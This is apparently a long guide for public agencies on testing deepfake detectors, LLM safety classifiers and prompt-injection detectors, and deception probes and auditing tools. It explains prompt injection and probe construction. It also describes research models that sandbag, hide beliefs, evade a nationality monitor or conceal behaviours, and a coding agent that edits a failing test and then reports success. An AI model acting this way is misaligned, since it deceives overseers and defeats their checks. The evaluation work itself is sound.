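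In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested nine commercial tools on 232 political images, and three of them on 173 political videos. Most of the images and videos had circulated on social media since 2018. Ten professional labellers judged each item by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes then checked the less certain cases against fact-checking sites and other evidence.

Lin and colleagues report a "false acceptance rate" for each tool without defining it. It must be the share of fakes that a tool accepts as genuine, because one language model in the test labeled every item fake and still had a rate of zero. At one point, however, they treat Hive's high rate on videos as a tendency to call real videos fake, which is the opposite error. Because the language model labeled everything fake, its accuracy of 86.2% on images and 81.5% on videos equals the share of fakes in each set. Those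 shares fit 200 fake images and 141 fake videos, but Lin and colleagues give 214 and 146 in their text.

With these totals, anyone can calculate both kinds of error from the published percentages. The table shows the results for four of the tools.

| Tool | Fake images missed | Genuine images flagged | Fake videos missed | Genuine videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 | not tested | not tested |
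| AI or Not | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |
| Hive | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 | 93 of 141 | 3 of 32 |
| Deepfake Detector | 117 of 200 | 0 of 32 | not tested | not tested |

On images, the better tools caught most fakes and raised few false alarms. On videos, Hive missed two thirds of the fakes, and AI or Not flagged more than half of the genuine videos. All three video tools were less accurate than a program that labels everything fake. The test included only 32 genuine items of each kind, so the false alarm rates are very uncertain. Hive raised one false alarm on images, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 16%.

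Some of the misses may be due to how the test defined "fake". Lin and colleagues counted memes, cartoons and ordinary Photoshop edits as fake, along with AI-generated images. A tool that looks only for traces of AI would correctly pass a Photoshop collage, but the test would count this as a miss. An election office that wants to catch any misleading picture should count it the same way, but a passport office that already has another check for ordinary editing might not.

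Accuracy was also misleading for Incode, an identity-checking product. It correctly classified 91% of the images it accepted, but its AUC was 53%, barely better than guessing. It rejects images with no face or only a very small one, so it was scored on a different set of images from its competitors.

### VendorBench-100

Deshmukh and colleagues published a harder test of image detectors, VendorBench-100, in July 2026. They chose its 79 fake and 21 genuine images to cover specific difficulties, such as face swaps on real selfies, stills from AI video and small AI edits to real photos. Most of the images are small, and 78 are no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The team tested 36 systems: five commercial detectors, 24 open detectors and seven general-purpose AI models that can examine images.

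| Commercial detector | Fake images caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 |

Gemini did best among the general-purpose models, catching 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagging one genuine image. Many of the open detectors did little better than guessing. One was 81% accurate because it labelled nearly everything fake, including 19 of the 21 genuine images. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore ranked the systems by a measure that gives no credit for labelling everything the same way.

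The low detection rates are partly due to high thresholds. Hive caught 30% of the fakes but had an AUC of 90%, so it usually gave fakes higher scores than genuine images. A lower threshold would catch more fakes but also cause some false alarms. A buyer who can change the threshold should compare products under a policy cap. If the vendor fixes the threshold, the buyer should use the two error rates in the table.

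Deshmukh and colleagues ran each system once and describe VendorBench-100 as a stress test, not an estimate of performance in normal use. A detector that flags none of 21 genuine images could still have a false positive rate of about 13%. The test can reveal weaknesses that a buyer should investigate, but it is much too small to show that a detector raises few false alarms.

### Audio

The largest recent comparison of audio detectors comes from Podonos, which publicly ranks them on 2,262 recordings of real speech and 2,262 AI-generated ones, and keeps the correct answers private. The fullest account of this comparison is *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026), a paper by three employees of the vendor Neural Defend.

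In the October 2026 ranking, Neural Defend's two models each made three errors in 4,524 recordings. Hive missed 30.5% of the AI-generated recordings and flagged 2.4% of the real ones. Reality Defender missed only 3.6% but flagged 53.7% of the real recordings, and it rejected 17% of all recordings, including every one shorter than 1.5 seconds. A bank using it at that setting would question more than half its genuine callers. Reality Defender was among the better products on images, so buyers should not assume that a vendor's results for one medium apply to another.

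Neural Defend ran its models itself and sent Podonos the answers, so Podonos could score them but not check how the company had produced them. Vendors also see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so poor results may never appear. The real speech came from public collections that developers may have used for training.

The ranking does not yet cover telephone calls. Podonos has prepared versions of the recordings with the narrow frequency range and compression of phone networks, but has not published results for them. An emergency call centre or a benefits office that identifies people by phone should wait for those results or record its own test calls.

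### Homeland Security's purchase of Hive

In September 2025 James O'Donnell reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Homeland Security Investigations, a US agency that investigates child exploitation among other crimes, had awarded Hive a $150,000 contract. The agency's investigators wanted to tell AI-generated images of child sexual abuse from images of real children, so that they could concentrate on real victims. According to O'Donnell, the agency justified skipping competitive bidding partly by citing Hive's work for the Pentagon and a 2024 University of Chicago study in which Hive beat four other detectors at recognising AI-generated art.

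*Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) compared how well five automated detectors and groups of people, including professional artists, could tell human art from AI-generated images. The researchers collected human art in seven styles and generated matching images with five AI models. Hive was the best automated detector, but it did worse on images altered to fool it.

The study covered paintings and other artworks, but investigators mostly need to judge realistic photographs, often compressed and of poor quality, so it did not test the intended use. Hive's chief executive told O'Donnell that the company had not trained the detector specifically on abuse images, but that the detector could recognise AI-generated content in general. That may be true, but the study cannot confirm it because it ranked detectors only on art.

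The consequences of errors also differ. An artist may lose a sale or a prize if a detector wrongly flags a painting as AI-generated, but if it wrongly flags a photo of a real child, investigators may give a victim lower priority. A missed fake mainly wastes investigators' time. The agency therefore needs a very low false positive rate on genuine photographs, and its policy could set a maximum.

Later tests give some idea of how Hive's products behave on material other than art.

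| Test | Fakes caught by Hive | Genuine items flagged by Hive |
|---|---|---|
| Political images (Lin and colleagues) | 163 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| Political videos (Lin and colleagues) | 48 of 141 | 3 of 32 |
| Difficult images (Deshmukh and colleagues) | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Speech (Selvarajan and colleagues, a vendor) | 69.5% of 2,262 | 2.4% of 2,262 |

The image results are mildly encouraging for this purchase, because Hive wrongly flagged only one of 53 genuine images. But with a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 10%, or 100 of every 1,000 photos of real children. The detection rates also varied so much that investigators could not treat an unflagged image as genuine.

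Even a perfect detector would not fully answer the investigators' question of whether there is a real victim. If someone uses AI to alter a photo of a real child, the detector would be right to flag the image, but the victim is still real. Deshmukh and colleagues found small AI edits to real photos the hardest kind of fake to detect. The agency therefore needs to decide how staff should handle partly altered images, and to test detectors on them separately.

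Outside laboratories generally cannot lawfully hold such images, so the agency is better placed than anyone else to run the test. It could use genuine images from closed cases where investigators identified the child, and fakes from cases where they found the generating software and its output on a suspect's computer. O'Donnell reported that the contract covered a three-month trial. That should be long enough to run the detector on several thousand images from closed cases before investigators use it to set priorities in open ones.

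## Testing safety classifiers for language models

An agency that runs its own chatbot has to monitor what people type into it and what it answers. A safety classifier does this automatically by labelling each message as safe or unsafe. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the British government's published guidance, has two such checks. The first blocks inappropriate questions and the second checks the language model's answers, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The Government Digital Service explains in its technical documentation that the second check looks for things like personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. Both checks are extra calls to a language model, but an agency can also buy a small model that only classifies messages.

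These checks face real attacks, including 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into an inappropriate or harmful response during its two pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search a mailbox or update a record. In an agent, a classifier can also check everything the tools return before it reaches the model.

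Both kinds of error do harm. If the classifier misses an attack, a harmful answer may reach a member of the public, or an agent may send a confidential file to a stranger. If it raises a false alarm, someone with a legitimate request gets no answer, or the agent cannot finish its task. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails*, a design record for GOV.UK Chat, describes a plan to pay particular attention to the false positive rate in live use, because false alarms would restrict what the service could do.

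### The false-alarm burden

Suppose a tax office's chatbot receives 100,000 legitimate requests a day. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% blocks 100 of them, and one with a rate of 2% blocks 2,000. If staff need three minutes to review each blocked request, the first classifier creates five hours of work a day and the second creates 100 hours, enough for about 13 full-time employees.

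Suppose attackers also send 100 malicious requests a day and each classifier catches 90. With the first classifier, 90 of 190 flags are correct, a precision of 47%. With the second, 90 of 2,090 are correct, or about 4%. Even a false positive rate of 1%, which researchers often use as a strict setting, would block 1,000 legitimate requests a day.

False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task can involve many checks. If an agent reads ten tool outputs per task and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, about 18% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are unrelated. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per output, about 1% of harmless tasks will.

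### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. This can work because the model receives instructions and data together as text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

Several companies and research groups offer detectors for these attacks, and buyers often compare them by their public benchmark scores. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) examined whether those scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent. Liu tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. BIPIA places attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming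 questions.

The two agent benchmarks list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the tools' outputs, which were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled every changed output as an attack. To compare the detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items in each test, much like the policy cap for text detectors. The table shows six of the fifteen detectors.

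| Detector | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged, default threshold | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
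| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

PIGuard, a prompt injection detector, ranked first on the BIPIA benchmark and thirteenth on the AgentDojo benchmark. According to Liu, a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai used parts of BIPIA to conclude that PIGuard detects indirect prompt injections effectively. An agency that relied on that conclusion to choose PIGuard for an AI agent could have missed nearly every attack like those in AgentDojo, unless it accepted many more false alarms.

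Liu used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two benchmarks' rankings agreed. Tau is the share of all possible pairs of detectors that the benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if agreements and disagreements balance, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. BIPIA and AgentDojo ranked 53 pairs the same way and 52 the opposite way, so tau was 0.01. A buyer who used the BIPIA ranking to predict which of two detectors would do better on AgentDojo would have been right about half the time, as with random guessing. The two agent benchmarks agreed on 67 pairs and disagreed on 38, a tau of 0.28. With only 15 detectors, unrelated rankings would produce a tau at least as far from zero as 0.28 about one time in six.

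False alarms were more predictable from one agent benchmark to the other. Liu ranked the detectors on each benchmark by how often they flagged harmless tool outputs, and the two rankings had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.67. But false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have stopped 69% of AgentDojo's tasks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change.

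Detectors probably catch a smaller share of attacks in real use than Liu reported, because attackers can adapt to a particular detector, while the attacks in the benchmarks are fixed. The agent benchmarks are simulations, and Liu could not include closed commercial services. Liu worked alone and used an AI model to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, but published the code so that others can check the results.

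### How training data inflates a score

PIGuard's training data explains its high score on BIPIA. The developers published the data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA items in it. Researchers call a test contaminated when its items, or very similar ones, appear in the training data. A detector may do well on a contaminated test because it recognises the material, even if it can't handle anything else.

Removing exact copies of training examples from a test set does not make the test independent of the training data. The BIPIA benchmark divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found none of the test half in the training data of the PIGuard classifier. When Liu scored PIGuard on the test half alone, its detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 95.1%. The two halves came from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts attacks from both into the same kinds of emails, tables and code.

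Training on an attack's wording also helped less than one might expect. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five relevant sources of its training data. Its developers had trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, which resemble what an agent reads.

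Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from these two detectors, because the developers of the other thirteen did not publish enough information to check. Liu's search also found only exact copies, so it may have missed some overlap.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the same effect in probes trained to separate attacks from harmless text. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, used prompts from 18 public collections. When the test items came from the same collections as the training items, the AUC was 99.6%. When Fomin tested the probes on a collection left entirely out of training, the AUC was 91.2%. Many collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could often get the right answer by recognising the source. A classifier trained to identify the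 source was right 96.6% of the time.

Young (2025) tested ten safety classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts were also of a different kind, so exposure to the public prompts during training may explain only part of the drop.

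### How conditions and thresholds change the result

Even without contamination, the best detector in one setting may not be the best in another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, May 2026) compared several kinds of detector on three sets of prompts held out of training. One set paired harmful requests with everyday instructions, another was a standard injection benchmark, and the third paired attacks with harmless prompts that contained suspicious-looking words.

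On the third set, a simple model that counts words had the best overall score, ahead of much larger language models. But when Akinrele and Gowda allowed only 1% false alarms, the word-counting model caught 23% of the attacks, while DeBERTa, one of the larger models, caught 35%. DeBERTa's result also varied widely when they retrained the model on different samples. Which detector is better therefore depends on how many false alarms the agency will accept.

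The researchers also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf product that uses the ProtectAI v2 detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 33% of the attacks in the standard benchmark, more than the comparison models did. On the set with harmless prompts that look suspicious, it caught 0.3% of attacks at the same false positive rate and none at a rate of 1%. That set is deliberately difficult, and few agencies receive only such prompts. But a police force or a hospital may receive many legitimate questions that mention weapons, drugs or self-harm.

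Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar weakness in a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 out of 1 on an ordinary test. F1 combines detection rate and precision into one number. The detector still blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. For the three kinds of detector that Shire and Kim trained themselves, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while wrongly blocking at most 10% of these prompts.

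Adding harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had written for the test, but many false alarms remained on prompts from public collections. If a vendor says it has fixed a false-alarm problem, the agency should check the fix on requests the vendor has not seen.

### The case for public benchmarks

A vendor can reasonably object to being judged by a buyer's private test, because nobody outside can check whether the buyer labelled the items correctly, and a small set written by one official may reflect that official's idea of an attack. Akinrele and Gowda chose public data partly to avoid this bias and partly so that others could compare results. Shire and Kim point out that outsiders cannot verify vendors' private tests either. They published their own test items with digital fingerprints that reveal any later change.

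Public benchmarks also let buyers compare many products at little cost. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a vendor of such products, tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including commercial ones, in *BELLS-O*. The best specialised classifiers detected harmful content about as well as the best general-purpose language models, with detection rates of 93% to 96%, and typically ran about five times faster. General-purpose models were usually better at detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, but two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) had found that simply asking a general-purpose model whether a request was harmful worked much better than the specialised products it tested.

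Such results are most useful for shortlisting tools when they include false positive rates on material like the agency's own. Waibl and colleagues left borderline cases out of their content tests, so the false positive rates from those tests are weak evidence of how often a tool would wrongly flag difficult but legitimate requests.

### A procedure for buyers

The agency should start with its own harmless traffic. For a chatbot, it should take a random sample of real requests and remove personal details. People who have not seen the classifier's output should remove any attacks from the sample. A false positive limit of 0.1% again requires about 3,000 requests without a false alarm. The agency should test sensitive but legitimate requests separately, because a random sample may contain few of them.

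For an agent, staff can copy Liu's method by running ordinary tasks in a test system filled with records they know to be harmless and saving everything the tools return. They should report both the share of tasks the classifier stops and the share of outputs it flags.

The agency should test with new, unpublished attacks and keep them from the vendor. Several people should write them, ideally with help from outside specialists, as when AISI took part in attack exercises on GOV.UK Chat. In an agent test, staff first run the tasks without attacks, then plant attacks wherever outsiders could write text and repeat the tasks. They should label an output as an attack if it differs from the one in the first run. Liu first searched the outputs for the attack text instead, but AgentDojo had reformatted it, so the search wrongly labelled every output containing one type of attack as harmless.

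The agency should also ask the vendor what training data it used and whether its terms allow this kind of test. Young left out commercial services because their terms restricted such testing.

The first test should use the vendor's default threshold, because the agency will be using it unless someone changes it. At its default threshold, the classifier PIGuard caught 73% of the attacks in AgentDojo but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. If the agency changes the threshold, it should repeat the test. It should also run the same test on a simple alternative, such as asking the language model it already pays for whether each message is harmful.

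The agency should repeat the test after every update, because a new version can be worse. ProtectAI's first detector flagged 3.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, and its second flagged 30.1%. For Meta's Prompt Guard, that rate fell from 31.9% in the first version to 0.6% in the larger model of the second version, but its detection rate on BIPIA also fell, from 36.0% to 10.4%. A threshold chosen for one version may also not suit the next. When Shire and Kim trained one model five times, changing only the random starting point, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

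Changes on the agency's side can matter just as much. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a piece of text. It flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's harmless outputs when they had a generic label and 4.4% when they were labeled as tool results. The agency should therefore also repeat the test whenever its own engineers change the data format or how they connect the classifier.

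## Testing interpretability tools and lie detectors for language models

Safety classifiers can't distinguish a language model's honest mistake from a deliberate lie, because the two may be worded identically. Some researchers hope that interpretability tools can find signs of deception in the model's activations instead. In tests so far, these tools have often detected lies that researchers instructed the model to tell, but they have done much worse at detecting other kinds of lies.

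### What the tools do

A probe gives each answer a score for one property, such as deception. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many "features", which researchers try to name by looking at the texts that trigger them. Other methods steer the model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations, or train a second model to describe activations in plain language. An auditing agent is a language model that looks for hidden behaviour in another model by talking to it and sometimes using these tools.

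Running a probe requires the model's activations. An agency can get them if it runs an open model on its own computers. Companies that sell access to a closed model over the internet usually don't supply them, so the agency would have to rely on the company to run the probe.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants agencies to favour interpretable AI, but neither it nor the researchers who ran the main tests name a public agency that has bought an interpretability tool or lie detector. An agency may have bought one without publicising it. The documented users are AI developers and research bodies such as AISI. Anthropic, for example, audited its model Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals before releasing it.

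### How to build a deception probe

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes a common method, which it takes from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025.

1. **Examples.** The developer takes about 200 simple statements and pairs each with two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The reply is the same in both cases, for example "The blue whale is the...", and the developer supplies it. The developer ignores the last five tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the probe cannot simply learn to tell true statements from false ones.
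2. **Activations.** A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. The developer records these numbers at one layer.
3. **Classifier.** A program finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one. With activations a₁, a₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the score is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b, where b is a constant. An answer's score is the average over its tokens.
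4. **Threshold.** The developer runs the probe on ordinary answers, assumes that they are honest, and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed.

The labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. Both instructions ask the model to pretend, so a probe may learn to distinguish two kinds of acting. Natarajan and colleagues believe instead that such probes detect an intention to deceive.

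A lie detector's threshold is easy to set wrongly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe had a detection rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges whole answers. When they set it using whole answers, the detection rate on a collection of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold was therefore probably too low, and the probe would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. Buyers should ask for the false positive rate testers measured on whole answers, as well as the vendor's target rate.

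### Why lies are hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test a deception detector, because nobody can watch a language model form a belief. They treat a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and it is strategic deception only if the model is trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

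Some deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A developer can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and the model may do so without aiming to mislead her. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think a simple habit is more likely. Either way, a lender would want to stop the behaviour, and could find it by comparing summaries of similar applicants of different nationalities, without knowing what the model believed.

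Role-play also makes it hard to decide whether a reply is a lie. In one prompt from MASK, a published test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in character and described its own rigid posture. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may not have been lying, just as a novelist isn't lying when writing a liar's dialogue. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts resembled real use, the newer and larger models mostly answered that they were implausible.

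A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suspect that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying, and a lie detector should not flag the claim.

### Five proposed solutions

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. One is to ignore intention and look for any statement the model believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would catch many deliberate lies. But testers would still have to establish what the model believed and decide whether role-play counts. This approach would also miss cases where a model misleads people by leaving something out.

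Testers could label a model's answers as honest or deceptive by reading its written reasoning. Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and if those steps include a plan to deceive, the deceptive label is fairly reliable. However, this method labels an answer as honest whenever the model deceives without writing about it. A tool that only recognised talk of lying would do well in such a test but would fail on a future model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

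A developer could give a model a known belief, for example by training it on thousands of documents that present an invented fact as true. The model doesn't always adopt the belief, especially if the fact is implausible. Testers therefore have to check whether the model holds the belief, as they would with any other model, and this is harder if the developer has also trained the model to hide it.

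Studying models as they do real tasks can provide better evidence, because an agent's actions may contradict its words. If a coding agent changes a failing test so that it passes and then reports success, the user has a record of both the change and the report. But real incidents have many possible explanations, and current models may rarely or never deceive strategically in ordinary use.

Finally, detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but nobody can check without confirmed examples of strategic lies. An agency that suspends a service because of an alert must be able to show that such alerts are usually right. Smith and colleagues consider all five approaches useful but do not think they solve the problem.

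### Results on other kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie, including some that nobody could spot from the conversation alone. According to Cooney and colleagues, earlier detectors did little better than guessing in many of the benchmark's settings.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) retested several probes on four of the Liars' Bench datasets, using Mistral Small 3.1. The table shows results for their basic probe, which they trained on other material, at the deeper of two layers. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. For the last column, they asked the model whether its last answer was deceptive, then trained a separate probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

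| Kind of lie | Detection rate | AUC | AUC when trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 99% | 84% | 100% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 10% | 56% | 100% |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 76% | 31% | 82% |
| Denying that it knows about a hazardous subject | 0% | 13% | 95% |

In the last two rows, the basic probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the probe caught 76% of the wrong answers to hazardous questions. But with an AUC of 31%, it must also have flagged more than half of the honest answers.

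The near-perfect scores in the last column suggest that the activations contain useful information, but a probe trained on one set may be detecting something specific to that set. Fomin found the same pattern in probes for prompt injection. More complicated probes helped only in some cases, and features from a sparse autoencoder did about as well as the raw activations.

Some of the errors may be in the labels. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check a version of the hazardous-question set made with Llama 3.3. The checking model's verdict differed from the label for 34% of the answers labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest.

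Natarajan and colleagues examined whether a better way of training probes would produce a general detector. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and the layer for only 2.7%. They then tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model. The standard probe's AUC averaged 69% and ranged from 37% to 98%. The best single replacement averaged only 72%.

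Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and trained a probe for each. Using the best of these probes for each set raised the average to 80%. But they picked those probes after seeing the results, which a buyer could not do. In a fairer check, they chose a probe using half of a set and tested it on the other half, where it ranked first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds.

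These results support their advice to decide which kind of deception matters, then buy or build a probe for it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because half of the ten sets came from MASK and may partly measure role-play. The standard probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction as deceptive, including a truthful answer about the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. A school whose chatbot helps pupils write stories could expect many such false alarms.

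### Models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at AISI tried to create tests in which it is clearer whether a model is lying. They first asked 31 open models trivia questions under a neutral prompt, kept the questions each model answered correctly, and then told the model either to answer honestly or to lie. The models ranged from 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

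Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. Some got English maths questions wrong on purpose but answered normally in other languages. Others assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. The models stated these beliefs in their written reasoning, and the researchers discarded answers where the reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

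They also checked whether some of the beliefs affected tasks outside the training data, such as French translations in which word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such tasks for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing gives 50%.

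| Detector | Lies on instruction, original Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 95% and 84% | 52% |
| Probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 93% and 88% | 65% |
| Classifier based on the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions | 76% and 80% | 50% |
| Another language model that reads the written reasoning | 97% and 95% | 82% |

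Cooney and colleagues developed the "did you lie?" probe, so they had no reason to exaggerate its failure. It still scored 85% when they told a model to keep the user's gender secret, which suggests that training the model to lie made the lies harder to detect. The older probe did no better than guessing on this secret, even when the model was following an instruction. The older probe's AUC on the trained lies was 75%, so its poor results were partly due to its threshold.

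The language model that read the reasoning had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. None of the 13 models had been trained to evade a detector, though a more dangerous model might be. Because all 13 came from two closely related models, the results do not show whether trained lies are easier or harder to detect in larger models.

Even the detectors with higher scores would work poorly for monitoring if lies are rare, a problem they share with polygraph screening. If 1% of answers are lies, and a detector catches 91% of them but also flags 9% of honest answers, about nine in ten flagged answers will be honest. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they could contribute to a wider audit.

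### Auditing tools

An audit looks for unwanted behaviour and does not always have to establish what the model believes. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess these behaviours. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

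The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool, which worked from outside the target model, was a helper model that wrote many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that used the model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model, and steering the model towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

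Several tools produced useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but the agent used them too little, could not pick out the relevant results, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A skilled human auditor might do better. Buyers should therefore test a tool together with the people or software that will use it.

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in an unmodified model. The agent also has to make ten guesses, and most will be wrong even in a successful run. An agency that copies this design should include unmodified models and allow the agent to report that it found nothing.

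### Should agencies favour interpretable AI?

The preference FAS proposes would apply especially to high-stakes work, and agencies comparing bids could count a poor understanding of how a system works against it. FAS hopes that interpretability will help developers correct outdated information, remove memorised secrets and block attempts to get around safety rules. But it acknowledges that the preference would require a ranking of systems by interpretability, which does not exist, and that it may be too early for standard measures.

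*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence from inside a model is useful but should not decide whether an agency may use the model. Knowing how a system works does not show that it suits a particular task or that anyone will notice when it fails. Hospitals let surgeons operate on the basis of exams, supervised practice and monitored results, without a theory of how each surgeon's brain works. One clinical study cited in the paper found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's activations and how well the model's answers dealt with them.

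Konrad and colleagues instead propose approving each use separately, and only if it meets all six of their conditions. The approval must be limited to a defined task, outsiders must be able to check the results, and someone must monitor the system after release. A named organisation must be responsible, affected people must be able to appeal, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing approval. Konrad and colleagues do not test whether meeting these conditions prevents harm.

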